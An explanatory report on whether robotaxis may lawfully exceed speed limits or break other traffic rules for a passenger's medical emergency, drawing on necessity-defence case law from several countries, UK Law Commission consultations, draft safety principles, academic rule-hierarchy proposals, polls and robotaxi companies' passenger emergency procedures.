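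The Court of Appeal held that necessity can excuse reckless driving only if circumstances forced the driver to drive that way to avoid death or serious injury to himself or somebody else. It took over a two-part test from an earlier case about threats:

- Did the driver, because of what he reasonably believed, have good cause to fear death or serious injury if he did not act as he did?
- Might a sober person of reasonable firmness have responded in the same way?

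Later courts describe the second part as requiring a reasonable and proportionate response. The appeal judges quashed Conway's conviction because the trial judge had not put this defence to the jury. They thought the jury would probably have convicted him anyway, so the ruling does not establish that his driving was justified.

Under this test, a driver may act on a danger to someone else, and may be wrong about that danger if the mistake is reasonable. On Conway's own account, there were no killers. By the same reasoning, a driver who speeds because a passenger has chest pain does not automatically lose the defence if the pain turns out to be indigestion.

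The violation also has to be necessary, not just the trip. The Court of Appeal contrasted Conway with an earlier driver who had claimed necessity while insisting that he drove carefully. The judges in that case answered that the necessity, if any, "was to drive, not to drive recklessly". In the chest-pain case, showing that the patient needed a hospital would not be enough, because the car can reach one lawfully in 14 minutes. The defence would have to show why the patient needed the 3 minutes that speeding saves.

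### How serious the illness has to be

An injury can be serious enough to support a defence without being life-threatening. In October 2010 James Pipe drove his girlfriend's 14-year-old nephew to hospital after the boy badly damaged ligaments in a football match. According to No5, the chambers of the barrister who defended Pipe, they had waited more than half an hour for an ambulance while the boy screamed in pain. A police officer recorded the car at 106 mph, which Pipe disputed. Magistrates convicted him and fined him £330, reasoning that his defence had to fail because the injury was not life-threatening.

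In 2012 a High Court judge held that this was the wrong test and quashed the conviction. The judge's reason was that the magistrates might have reached a different conclusion with the right test, according to LCCSA's *James Pipe v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2012), a case note from an association of London criminal solicitors. The judge did not send the case back to the magistrates, so no court decided whether the injury was serious enough or whether driving at 106 mph was a proportionate response.

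The seriousness of the emergency also matters in Austrian cases. The UVS Oberösterreich (2003), an administrative tribunal, dropped a speeding case in which the driver's spouse, who had cancer of the larynx, had a coughing fit and feared suffocating. Another decision, published in the legal database JUSLINE, concerns a woman who drove at 173 km/h because her passenger had severe nausea and acute diarrhoea. It accepts that the passenger may have been unable to continue the journey, but holds that this could neither justify nor excuse the speed.

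The violation must also be capable of helping. LCCSA's *Director of Public Prosecutions v Hicks* (2002) describes a man who drove after drinking to buy medicine for his ill daughter. The defence failed because the judge reasoned that she was either in no serious danger or in a danger that the medicine would not have relieved. A passenger who asks a robotaxi to speed to a pharmacy could meet the same objection.

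### Whether there was a lawful way to get help

A driver with a seriously ill passenger can still lose the defence of necessity by overlooking a lawful alternative. Casemine's *Moss v. Howdle* summarises a 1997 Scottish appeal in which a passenger on a motorway suddenly shouted out in pain without giving a cause, and the driver sped to the nearest service area. The court accepted that a medical emergency can amount to necessity and that a driver may act to save a companion, but it upheld the conviction. The driver had not stopped to find out what was wrong, and he had thought of using a mobile phone but had not done so.

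A higher court in Düsseldorf, Germany, refused the defence even though the emergency was real. Verkehrsrecht aktuell's *Rechtfertigung der Geschwindigkeitsüberschreitung durch Notstand* (2021), a note in a journal for traffic lawyers, describes a doctor who sped to hospital with his pregnant wife, whose life was in acute danger. He said he had wanted to spare the ambulance service, which had to disinfect its vehicles after each call during the pandemic, and that in his experience an ambulance took 15 minutes to come. German law can justify speeding if a gravely ill person cannot get help quickly enough any other way. But speeding must also be a suitable way to avert the danger, and the court held that it was not, because the doctor could have called an ambulance.

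Austria's Administrative Court ruled similarly in a decision published on JUSLINE. It found no necessity where a driver took a person in a worrying condition to hospital without checking whether other transport was available. The court had ambulances particularly in mind, since they can legally exceed speed limits on emergency journeys.

The Canadian test makes the alternatives a separate requirement. The Provincial Court of Nova Scotia's *R. v. Pleau* (2013) applied three conditions from the country's Supreme Court:

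- The danger must be imminent.
- The driver must have no reasonable legal alternative.
- The harm the driver causes must not be out of proportion to the harm avoided.

Canadian judges assess whether the danger was imminent and whether the driver had a reasonable legal alternative from the position of a reasonable person in the driver's situation. They assess proportionality without regard to the driver's own view, and the harm avoided need only be comparable to the harm inflicted, not clearly greater. The Canadian test for danger looks stricter than the English test in Conway, because it requires the harm to be "virtually certain to occur", whereas Conway requires good cause to fear it.

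Roger Pleau still met all three conditions. He and a friend had been drinking and went outside to smoke. The friend gashed his head on a stair rail on the way out, then became incoherent and short of breath. The door had locked behind them, their wives had the keys, and neither man had a mobile phone. Pleau drove his friend to hospital while over the alcohol limit, and a nurse there called the police. The judge acquitted him, accepting that finding help any other way would have taken time Pleau did not think he had. The judge added that such evidence would rarely succeed.

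Pleau had no phone, while the German doctor, who faced a different charge in a different country, could have called an ambulance. A robotaxi passenger's situation is much more like the doctor's, because the car can connect to a remote assistant and the passenger can call the emergency number. A court would probably ask whether anyone had requested an ambulance and how long it would have taken to arrive.

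The driver need not be the person who looks for other help. In the High Court's *Director of Public Prosecutions v Ubhi* (2003), an English student who had been drinking drove his sister towards hospital after she fell in the bathroom. She was screaming in pain and struggling to breathe. Her boyfriend had gone to call for help and came back five minutes later, saying he could not get an ambulance. One taxi firm had not answered, and another had quoted a wait of 30 minutes. The judge accepted that a reasonable person may stay with a patient while somebody else looks for help. The test is then whether a reasonable person would have believed what that helper reported. For a driverless car, this would allow a remote assistant to speak to the dispatcher while the passenger looked after the patient.

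### What a court can find out afterwards

The hospital examined Ubhi's sister and released her within an hour with advice and painkillers. The High Court held that the hospital's findings were only partly relevant, and that the test was whether a reasonable person faced with the same facts as Ubhi would have treated them as a genuine emergency. The magistrates had instead asked what Ubhi himself believed, so the judge sent the case to a different bench to be reheard.

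A Swiss ruling shows how a court may handle chest pain that nobody can verify. The Obergericht des Kantons Zürich (2022), the canton's high court, heard the case of a man who was driving home on a motorway at night when his wife told him she felt pressure on her chest. She had a heart condition, had forgotten her tablets that morning and had none with her. A speed camera recorded the car at 200 km/h, 80 km/h over the limit. He was heading for the medicine at home because the couple expected a long wait at a hospital.

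The prosecution had appealed against the driver's acquittal, arguing that the emergency was made up. The court found that nobody could establish afterwards whether his wife's life had been in danger, and it gave him the benefit of the doubt. It relied on the couple's consistent statements, her prescriptions and her medical records. The judges were puzzled that he claimed to have kept to the limit after the camera flashed, even though his wife's condition had not improved. They concluded that he was probably understating his later speed to protect himself.

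Although the emergency was accepted, Swiss law justified the speed only if the driver had no other way to avert the danger and protected a more important interest than the one he harmed. The prosecution argued that extreme speeding cannot meet that standard because it also endangers lives. The driver said he had meant to go no faster than 160 km/h and blamed the power of his son's sports car for exceeding that speed. A speed cap in a driverless car's software would at least prevent that kind of accidental excess.

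A criminal court gives a defendant the benefit of the doubt to avoid punishing an innocent person for a drive that is already over. A car could not simply do the same for a passenger before speeding, because other road users would bear the risk that the passenger's claim was false.

An immediate check can sometimes settle sooner whether an emergency was real. According to Ddorf-Aktuell's *Düsseldorf*, a local news report, police stopped a woman driving at 124 km/h in a 60 km/h zone. She said she was driving to hospital because a numb thumb had set off a panic attack and breathlessness. An ambulance crew at the scene could not confirm her symptoms, and the report describes the emergency as an excuse. Such a check confirms symptoms more reliably than it rules them out, because a panic attack can pass before help arrives.

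What people do later is weaker evidence of whether there was an emergency. In *Fuzeta v. Attorney-General* (Supreme Court of Gibraltar, 2003), an 80-year-old man had made a U-turn on a pedestrian crossing because his wife, a dialysis patient, urgently needed a toilet. The prosecution argued that there was no real emergency because the couple went shopping afterwards. The judge allowed the man's appeal because the magistrates had not properly examined whether his belief and response were reasonable.

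### Where the excuse ends on the journey

A necessity defence may cover only part of a journey. The clearest rulings concern drivers who were over the alcohol limit and fleeing violence. In the High Court case *Crown Prosecution Service v Brown* (2007), a man heard that three men were coming to beat him up and set off for his grandmother's house, about seven miles away. Police stopped him after about three miles. He knew nobody was chasing him. The court found that any excuse for driving had ended long before the police stopped him, so it did not need to decide whether he had been entitled to set off.

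The High Court relied on an earlier case in which a man escaped an attack in a pub car park and then drove up to two miles home without checking whether anyone was following. The judges in that case held that necessity could cover only the first part of the drive. He could have pulled into a side road and walked the rest of the way.

New information can also end the excuse. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Mullally* (2006), a driver called the police after her sister's partner assaulted her, then left in her car. As she drove back past the address, her daughter told her that the police had arrived, but she carried on towards her home, more than half a mile away. Magistrates acquitted her because her fear had lasted throughout the journey. The High Court overturned the acquittal, holding that once she knew the police were there, a reasonable person would have relied on their protection.

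None of these drivers was carrying a patient, but the reasoning fits a medical trip. If the pain stops, or an ambulance crew is ready to meet the car round the next corner, there is no longer a reason to speed, even if the passenger is still frightened. An exception in the car's speed rule would reproduce part of this limit if it ended when the emergency claim was withdrawn or went unconfirmed for a few minutes, though somebody would still have to tell the car that the ambulance had arrived.

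### Reduced penalties

Courts can also recognise an emergency without excusing the offence. In England, a court can spare a convicted drink-driver the usual disqualification if it finds "special reasons". Ubhi had pleaded guilty and asked only to be spared disqualification on that basis. The magistrates agreed because, they said, he had acted under duress of circumstances, but this confused special reasons with a defence. The High Court pointed out that duress of circumstances is a complete defence, so a driver who acted under it has committed no offence to mitigate.

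Special reasons are also hard to establish. Courts apply guidance from 1974 that reserves them for "clear and compelling circumstances". Magistrates must assess objectively how acute the emergency was, what other transport or help was available, and how well the person drove. These factors are so similar to the test for necessity that one judge has suggested treating any genuine emergency of this kind as a complete defence.

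A driver whose necessity defence fails might still keep his licence. The High Court of Justiciary's *Neil Grant Dawson v. Procurator Fiscal, Elgin* (1999), a Scottish ruling, gives the example of a driver who acts not unreasonably but misses an alternative he should have considered. A regulator could treat a robotaxi company similarly, by recording a violation but reducing the penalty if the staff had good grounds to believe the passenger.

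Dawson got neither form of relief. He was an off-duty fireman who drove a fire engine to a crash after drinking. When a paramedic shouted for somebody to clear the way for an ambulance, he reversed the engine into a police car. Everyone accepted that the casualty was in immediate danger, but the court held that necessity requires a "conscious dilemma" between breaking the law and risking a life. Dawson had faced no such dilemma, because it had never occurred to him that he should not be driving.

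### Hired drivers and exempt vehicles

A 1948 New Zealand case is the closest parallel to a taxi with an emergency unlock. The newspaper report *Speeding Charge Dismissed* (The Press, 1948) describes the trial of Gerald Elgar, a taxi driver who had exceeded the speed limit while taking a maternity patient to hospital. His lawyer relied on a 1938 statute rather than on necessity, arguing that the taxi had been serving as an ambulance on an urgent call and that the statute exempted such vehicles from the limit.

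The magistrate agreed and dismissed the charge, adding that any driver who answered such a call could exceed the limit. The prosecutor objected that private cars could then speed like ambulances. Robotaxis would raise the same worry on a larger scale, because one company's rule would apply to its whole fleet.

*Uber driver reached 178km/h in rush for hospital* (Farmer News, 2025) reports that Australian police recorded a Melbourne Uber driver at 178 km/h, nearly 70 km/h over the limit, with five passengers. He said that a friend had been vomiting in the back seat and had asked him to drive to the nearest hospital. He pleaded guilty, so the court did not have to rule on necessity. The magistrate disqualified him from driving for 12 months, fined him $500 without recording a conviction, and told him there had been better ways to deal with his friend's illness. Because the patient was a friend,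 this was probably not a paid trip, so the case is better evidence about extreme speed than about the duties of a hired driver.

Unlike Elgar's exemption, which depended on what the taxi was doing at the time, other exemptions depend on what a vehicle is normally used for. Police reported two volunteers from Hatzola, a Jewish emergency first-aid service, for driving to a road accident near Manchester in their own cars with sirens and blue lights, which the law allowed only on emergency vehicles. The volunteers had arrived about eight minutes before the public ambulance. Their service's average response time was under two minutes, compared with seven to ten for public ambulances.

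A district judge acquitted the Hatzola drivers, but the High Court reversed the decision in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Issler & Anor* (2014). The regulations exempted vehicles "used for ambulance purposes", and an earlier ruling had limited this to vehicles that mainly carry sick, injured or disabled people. The Hatzola cars mainly carried trained volunteers and their equipment, so the exemption did not apply, even though the drivers were paramedics responding to a real accident. Both High Court judges regretted the result and suggested that the government or Parliament widen the exemption, which, as they read it, also excluded the health service's own fast-response cars.

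A robotaxi mainly carries ordinary passengers, so it would presumably fail this test even with a dying patient on board. Speed limits may be different. The High Court noted that the exemption from speed limits covers a vehicle "being used" for certain purposes, so it depends on how the vehicle is being used at the time. That wording makes an argument like Elgar's stronger, but the judges did not have to decide the point, and Parliament had also provided for training requirements for people who drive emergency vehicles at high speed.

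When an exemption depends on a vehicle's registered status, the car's software can read that status from a stored record, and nobody has to assess a patient before the exemption applies. An exemption that depends on the occasion can cover an ordinary taxi, but somebody has to decide whether the passenger's claim is good enough.

### What a car could judge during the trip

Courts apply much the same conditions in these cases. Some conditions depend on facts that a car or a remote assistant could collect on the way to hospital, while others require a judgment that only a court would make, usually much later.

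| Condition | During the trip | In court afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Reported symptoms and anything visible on the cabin camera, but no diagnosis | Medical records and witnesses |
| Belief | What the passenger said, and who accepted it | Whether a reasonable person would have believed it |
| Alternatives | Ambulance arrival time and lawful driving time to hospital | Whether anyone overlooked another option |
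| Proportion | Speed over the limit, expected minutes saved and nearby road users | Whether the benefit was worth the danger |
| Duration | Time since the last confirmation, and any withdrawal or change of destination | Whether the speeding went on too long |
| Later proof | Not available, though the car can save evidence | The hospital's findings and what the passenger did next |

A connected car has its greatest advantage over a human driver in meeting the condition on alternatives. Pleau had no phone, and Ubhi had to rely on what his sister's boyfriend told him. A driverless car could allow no rule-breaking until a remote assistant had asked how soon an ambulance could arrive. It could also compare that time with how long the drive would take within the law, which the German doctor apparently did only from experience. This check wouldn't require anybody to diagnose the passenger.

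The car can predict how much time extra speed would save, but that only partly determines whether breaking the rule is proportionate. A court might accept 20 km/h over the limit for the chest-pain patient but reject the faster trip through two red lights, because Conway's test covers how a person drove as well as the decision to hurry. Designers can set a cap based on what they expect a court to accept, but the rulings do not specify what it should be.

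Belief is the hardest condition to apply to a machine. In England, the Court of Appeal required a reasonable belief in Conway's case, while the High Court in Mullally's case required a genuine belief and applied the standard of reasonableness to her response. Both versions require a person who believed something. Under Dawson's case, the person must also have faced a dilemma. A car that speeds whenever somebody presses a button has not faced one, and neither have the developers who programmed it in advance. A court would at least have a human decision to examine if a remote assistant had questioned the passenger, checked the ambulance's arrival time and then approved the extra speed.

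## What regulators, ethicists and the public say about automated cars breaking rules

Courts judge one driver after the event, but a regulator has to decide beforehand what a company may program its cars to do. In 2018, two official bodies that recommend changes to British law asked the public about this. They did not ask about sick passengers, so the answers are only indirectly relevant to whether a car may break traffic rules in a medical emergency.

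### What the Law Commissions asked

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's 2018 consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* used three examples of rule-breaking: exceeding the speed limit, mounting the pavement, and edging through pedestrians who block the road.

The commissions asked whether an automated car should ever be able to exceed the speed limit "within current accepted tolerances". They listed three possible reasons for allowing it, which were to avoid a collision, to avoid braking sharply where the limit drops, and to keep traffic flowing. Under police guidance, officers normally issue a fixed penalty only when a driver exceeds the limit by at least 10% plus 2 mph, or 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. On a 50 km/h road, the same formula gives about 58 km/h. The question therefore covered roughly 8 km/h of extra speed, while the 11-minute trip in the chest-pain case requires 20 km/h.

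They also warned that speed limits are harder to program than they look. In a US experiment they describe, a person drove at the speed limit for just over an hour, and 52 programmers then wrote code to count the speeding offences in the recorded data. The programs found between 0 and 932. Much of the difference came from how much tolerance the programmers allowed and how they decided when one offence ended and the next began, so even a company that promises strict obedience has to decide how to measure it.

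British law already has an emergency exception for driving on pavements. Section 34 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 forbids driving on a footpath, but a court cannot convict a driver who proves that they did so to save life, put out a fire or meet a similar emergency. The commissions found very little case law on this clause. An 1835 act covering England also bans driving on footpaths and has no written exception. Drafters could copy the 1988 clause to create a medical exception to the speed limit, but it depends on the driver's purpose. In a driverless car, someone else's purpose would have to count, presumably the passenger's or the remote assistant's.

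### How the answers divided

The consultation drew 178 responses from carmakers, police forces, insurers, safety groups and individuals, among others. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission report in their 2019 analysis that 123 respondents addressed speeding. About 60 thought an automated car should never speed, and a similar number thought it might sometimes need to. Nobody wanted automated cars to travel much faster than the limit on ordinary roads, at least for now. That rules out the trip at 50 km/h over the limit and probably the one at 20 km/h over.

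The International Underwriting Association, which represents insurers, came closest to addressing a passenger's request to break a rule. It accepted that a car might speed up to overtake safely, but said that a car should never exceed the limit because a user asked it to. It did not mention emergencies, and may have been thinking of impatient users.

Of the 124 respondents who addressed pavements, 56% expressly supported a car mounting one to let an emergency vehicle pass, 52% to avoid a collision and 37% to keep traffic moving. Most of these respondents would therefore let a car break a rule to help a patient in an ambulance. But the car would do so slowly (one transport body suggested no more than about 5 km/h), and nobody would have to decide whether the emergency was real.

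The Metropolitan Police wanted cars to obey all relevant law and left any deviation to the "user-in-charge", the commissions' term for a person who is qualified and fit to drive and can take over the controls. A robotaxi has no such person, and a passenger with chest pain would be poorly suited to the role, so the police position would in effect require robotaxis to obey the law strictly.

The RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, argued that the public already accepts a "hierarchy of rules". Its examples were driving onto an empty footway to avoid a child and pulling into a bus lane to let an ambulance through. It wanted the debate about such exceptions to include human drivers.

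These percentages do not measure public opinion. The respondents chose to take part, many had a commercial or campaigning interest, and a national organisation counted the same as one member of the public.

### From the consultation to the draft safety principles

The summary edition of the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* proposes that when an automated system does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, a safety agency should investigate why. The agency could then order improvements, fine the company or withdraw the system's approval. A company whose cars sped to hospital would have to justify how it programmed them, as well as the individual trip. The commissions did not expect to write a complete digital version of the Highway Code themselves.

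The commissions' final report of January 2022 recommended that the government publish a safety standard for automated vehicles, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). Everyone the commissions consulted agreed that these vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed on how much safer, so the commissions left that choice to ministers.

The Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm CMS. To pass the Act's self-driving test, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously "safely and legally". The Act also requires a statement of safety principles, and the department published ten draft principles in June 2026. The first is that self-driving vehicles should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, including speed limits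 and signs. That principle contains no exception for a medical emergency or for any of the reasons for speeding that the commissions raised in 2018.

The draft's sixth principle calls for cars to minimise risk to their occupants and to other road users, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group. An operator could cite the first half to justify speeding to hospital, and a pedestrians' group could use the second half to oppose it. The department numbered the principles but did not rank them, so a planner could not use them as a rule hierarchy. They are also guidance, to which the minister must have "particular regard" when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle.

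Police authority might offer a better legal basis for an unlock than a passenger's request. In their 2018 paper, the commissions noted that British courts allow a constable to direct people to disobey traffic regulations when this is reasonably necessary to protect life or property. Under the eighth draft principle, cars should respond safely to instructions from the emergency services. If a police officer approved the unlock, both could support it, although a court would still have to accept a direction given from a distance, and an ambulance dispatcher does not have a constable's authority to give one.

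The department considered a principle on passenger wellbeing but left it out because it thought other parts of the regulatory system suited the subject better. Companies that run cars without a user-in-charge will need a licence and have general responsibility for problems during a journey. A passenger's illness would presumably fall under that licence.

The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026. ITS UK, a transport technology association, supports the ten principles as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

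### A duty of care to everyone on the road

Gerdes and several co-authors have turned the view that a car may break traffic law only to avoid a collision into written rules. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, treat driving as a social contract. Its terms come from the traffic code and also from court rulings, the necessity defence and the duty of care that each road user owes the others. They derive a ranked set of rules for an automated car:

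1. It keeps its duty of care to every road user, and never breaches its duty to one in order to resolve a conflict with another.
2. It sets aside a traffic rule when this is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, no lawful action would avoid it, obeying would do greater harm, and the manoeuvre breaches no duty to anyone else.
3. Otherwise it follows explicit traffic rules. Where the law calls for judgement, it may choose manoeuvres that help traffic move if they carry no unreasonable risk.

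Like Gerdes's original principle, these rules forbid both fast trips in the chest-pain case. But D'Amato and colleagues also cite more permissive law. In *People v. Morris*, a California appeal about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody can be expected to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". They also mention the legal scholar Henry Prakken, who pointed to case law that accepts running a red light to take an injured person to hospital. If court rulings are part of the social contract, it should arguably include a hospital exception.

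A designer could write one by replacing "imminent collision" in the second rule with "imminent death or serious injury". The condition about other people's safety would then mostly determine when the car could break a rule. D'Amato and colleagues express the duty of care as a minimum distance from other road users, which may depend on speed, road surface and whether the other road user is a pedestrian or a vehicle. By that test, 70 km/h might be acceptable on an empty 50 km/h road but not past a busy crossing. Running a red light into crossing traffic would almost always fail.

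With a minimum distance, as with a risk threshold, the car does not have to eliminate the risk to people outside it. Someone would still have to judge whether the distance is long enough at the higher speed.

D'Amato and colleagues do not want companies to make their own exceptions to clear rules. They recommend that developers raise a rule with the regulator if they think it holds up traffic without improving safety. A company that wanted a medical exception could do the same and ask for a change in the law.

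### Goals set in public

A 2020 expert report for the European Commission by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues was more open to rule-breaking. Its fourth recommendation was to consider carefully when automated vehicles might be allowed to break traffic rules. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, set out to show how this could work.

Researchers used the British consultation responses and informally asked experts they knew about speeding and mounting the kerb. The answers conflicted even on these simple cases. One suggestion was to limit permitted speeding to 5 or 10 seconds, which suits overtaking but would be useless for a hospital trip where the car would speed for 11 minutes.

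Reed and colleagues conclude that nobody can write explicit rules for every situation, and that a car cannot learn society's values from examples of driving. They propose an "ethical goal function", a mathematical statement of how good or bad each outcome is. Public bodies would draw it up after consulting citizens, test it in simulation and revise it with experience. The car would then choose the action that scores best. Whether it exceeded a speed limit might depend on the collision risk, the road, the weather and other road users' behaviour.

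Their list of factors does not include a passenger's illness, but a public body could add it. The function would then resemble the calculation that added crash deaths to deaths from delay, and elected politicians would be accountable for the weights. Public consultation can settle how much a minute matters to a real patient, but it cannot establish whether a particular passenger is really ill.

They also leave open whether the function should guide the car all the time, which would make speed limits one consideration among many, or only in emergencies. The second option would require someone to define an emergency, which is the difficulty they hoped to avoid.

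Reed and colleagues firmly oppose letting users choose the values a car follows. In 2017, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor suggested an "ethical knob" that would let an occupant set the car to favour other people, treat everyone equally or favour the passengers. Reed and colleagues object that a passenger who set it to favour the passengers might cause the death of a pedestrian who would otherwise have lived.

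An emergency button would give the passenger less power than the knob, provided that a public authority decided which rules the car could break when it was pressed. But the passenger would still choose when to press it. If no one checked whether the emergency was real, passengers could use the button to put their own interests first, within the limits the authority had set.

### The case for strict obedience

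Much of the case against speeding concerns physical effects that do not depend on who is driving or why. In the consultation, John Parkin, a transport professor, said that a faster car has less time to detect a hazard and react, and hits with more energy. The research body Transport Systems Catapult added that a pedestrian struck at 35 mph suffers much more serious harm than one struck at 30, and that other road users have less time to get out of the way.

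The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS) gave the fullest statement. It argued that enforcement tolerances reflect police priorities and the limits of measuring equipment, and do not permit anyone to speed. It also doubted that a manufacturer could escape liability for a crash if it had deliberately programmed the car to break the law. PACTS answered the claim that cars sometimes have to speed out of danger by saying that a well-designed car would avoid such situations.

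That last reply is weaker in a medical emergency, because careful driving cannot prevent a passenger's heart attack. PACTS also thought it wrong to let automated cars do what is illegal for human drivers, but in a medical emergency a human driver can sometimes rely on the defence of necessity. Equal treatment would give a patient in a robotaxi some comparable option, though not necessarily a programmed permission to speed.

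Competition is another reason for strictness. Transport Systems Catapult warned that any tolerance would become the new limit as manufacturers tried to make their cars attractive. Robotaxi companies could also compete by accepting emergency claims more readily. A regulator's cap would limit the speed they could offer, but they could still accept weaker evidence of an emergency.

Other road users also rely on cars to be predictable. Reed and colleagues note that people who expect automated cars to always stop at red lights may be unprepared for one that does not. Ordinary robotaxis lack the siren and flashing lights that an ambulance uses to warn them.

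The strongest objection may be that every car in a fleet would make the same choice. Goodall (2016), in *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?*, discusses a car that moves slightly away from a large truck and so closer to a small car on its other side. It hardly matters if one driver does this, but if every driverless car did, it could shift a substantial amount of risk onto people in small cars. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summarises 80 responses to a call for evidence on the safety principles. Some respondents raised the related worry that automated vehicles may vary less than human drivers and so may be consistently wrong in certain situations.

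A human driver may face an emergency trip to hospital once in a lifetime. A fleet that gives 500,000 rides a week and receives one emergency claim in every 20,000 rides (invented figures) would face the decision whether to break traffic rules 1,300 times a year. If its policy for these decisions overestimated the benefit of speed, the fleet could repeat the mistake on every one of those trips.

A uniform rule is also easy to exploit. Once passengers learned what to say to make one car go faster, the same words would work in every car. The 2018 consultation paper mentions a trial in which pedestrians knowingly obstructed driverless minibuses about once every three hours. Those pedestrians had little to gain, so a passenger in a hurry would have a stronger motive to exploit the system.

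However, a fleet that never speeds also repeats one decision 1,300 times a year, and if that decision is wrong, it harms patients. A company can also correct a bad rule in every car at once, which nobody can do with human drivers. The fleet objection is therefore a strong argument against an untested, unmonitored exception, but a weaker one against a narrow exception that a regulator can withdraw.

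D'Amato and colleagues give a reason for lawmakers, rather than companies, to set even that exception. If automated cars strictly follow the traffic code, changing the code changes how they drive, which gives lawmakers more control over road safety than they have ever had with human drivers. Exceptions made by companies would weaken that control, but a medical exception written into the code would preserve it.

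### What motorists told the RAC

Goodall remarks that most people would probably favour speeding on an emergency trip to hospital. He offers no survey to support this. The nearest figures come from the motoring organisation RAC, which questioned 2,201 motorists on its opinion panel in January 2019 and included the results in its response to the Law Commissions. It asked whether automated vehicles should be able to exceed the speed limit, within the tolerance in the police guidance, for three different reasons:

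| Reason for exceeding the limit | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| It helped to maintain traffic flow | 68% | 32% |
| It prevented overly sharp braking on reaching a lower limit | 75% | 25% |
| It was in the interests of safety, such as overtaking quickly to avoid a collision | 85% | 15% |

Support was highest when the reason was safety, so a majority might well approve of breaking rules to reach a hospital. But the poll did not ask about medical emergencies, red lights or settings that a passenger controls. It also covered only slight speeding, and someone who accepts 35 mph in a 30 mph zone may not accept 20 km/h over the limit for 11 minutes.

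The RAC surveyed motorists, who have more to gain from faster cars than pedestrians who never drive. Its questions also mentioned a benefit in each case but no drawback. Support might have been lower if the RAC had mentioned a higher risk to people crossing the road.

Reed and colleagues report another poll, at a European conference in 2021, in which every audience member who voted agreed that automated cars should put safety above goals such as comfort and travel time. This does not settle the medical case either, because travel time affects the patient's safety.

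A survey that did ask about a hospital trip would also have limits. Respondents would probably picture a real emergency, but some passengers would get an unlock through mistaken or false claims. Respondents' answers would have no consequences for them, and might change depending on whether they imagined being the patient, the patient's child or a cyclist at the next junction. Majority support also doesn't make a policy fair. D'Amato and colleagues cite the Moral Machine, an online project that asked people whom a car should spare in a crash. US participants preferred deaths to fall on people who were old, obese or had criminal records.

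A more useful survey would have some respondents answer as the passenger and others as a pedestrian on the route. Researchers would tell them how many minutes the car would save, how much the crash risk would rise, what share of emergency claims were false and how soon an ambulance could arrive. By varying these figures, researchers could find the point at which people stop supporting the faster trip.

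## Medical incidents in driverless taxis

Robotaxi companies publish instructions for passengers and emergency crews, and news reports describe some of the medical incidents in their cars. In these sources, staff talk to passengers, stop or redirect cars, and call 911. None of the accounts mentions a car that broke a traffic rule for a sick passenger.

### How a sick passenger gets help

Zoox gives detailed instructions. According to Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025), passengers should contact its support staff immediately if they feel sick, and should dial 911 themselves if their life is in danger. Someone who uses the emergency button goes through these steps:

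1. The passenger presses the button above the seats. It calls Zoox's support staff, not 911, and the call may take a moment to connect.
2. A remote assistant speaks to the passenger and can listen to and watch the cabin live.
3. The assistant deals with the problem, has the car pull over, contacts first responders, or combines these.
4. If the assistant chooses to stop the car, it pulls over when it is safe to do so, which may not be immediately.

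Driving to a hospital is not among the listed options. Zoox takes a similar approach in its plan for test cars that carry an employee as a safety operator. If the operator is incapacitated, remote staff can have the car pull over and can contact first responders (Zoox, 2025).

Waymo passengers can also contact support or 911. Waymo warns that if a passenger's personal security is threatened, the car may stay where it is until the police arrive. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), a manual for police, fire and ambulance crews, has sections on collisions, traffic stops, towing, fires and flooded cars, but none on passengers who fall ill.

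A Waymo can detect that it has been in a collision. It then brakes to a stop and notifies staff, who call 911 if warranted. If someone falls ill, however, a passenger has to report it or staff have to notice.

Waymo divides the work between several teams. Rider Support talks to passengers, Remote Assistance helps the cars, Event Response talks to emergency crews, and Roadside Assistance goes to the scene. The person who hears about a passenger's chest pain may therefore be unable to advise the car. If Waymo wanted a remote assistant to approve extra speed, it would have to connect Rider Support and Remote Assistance quickly or give one person both jobs.

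Tesla's cars have two safety features that could interrupt a trip to hospital. According to Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), the car leaves autonomous mode and parks if a passenger's seat belt comes undone. It cannot drive itself again until a Tesla representative has reviewed the incident and restarted it. A passenger who unbuckled to lie down, or to help a friend who had collapsed, might therefore stop the car. The car also tries to pull over if it has connection problems, so the trip could end just as the passenger loses contact with the remote assistant.

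Both features make sense on an ordinary trip, but Tesla would have to decide whether to relax them for a medical trip. Driving with an unbuckled passenger is more dangerous at 20 km/h over the speed limit than within it. Zoox has a milder seat-belt rule. Its staff remind passengers to buckle up and may end the ride if they don't.

### Changing the destination to a hospital

Waymo riders can change their destination during a trip, so a patient or a companion could redirect the car to a hospital. The car can get there only if the hospital is inside the area where Waymo operates without drivers. If it is outside that area, the passenger would need an ambulance or another car, even if the robotaxi were allowed to break traffic rules.

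Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) also restricts its driverless cars in San Francisco to roads with limits of up to 25 mph (40 km/h). An allowance of 20 km/h over the limit would let them drive at up to about 37 mph on those streets. Zoox's cars already drive at similar speeds in Foster City, where they use roads with limits of up to 40 mph, but the company would have to test that speed on San Francisco's streets before allowing it in an emergency.

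A patient who has collapsed cannot use the screen, so it matters whether staff can redirect the car without the passenger's help. A police case from July 2026 suggests that they can, though the reports differ. *Waymo Robotaxi Drives Law-Breaking Riders Straight To Police* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that a Waymo delivered two teenagers to a California police department. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) reports that the company disabled the car and alerted the police while the two 15-year-olds were allegedly drinking alcohol and shooting toy guns from it.

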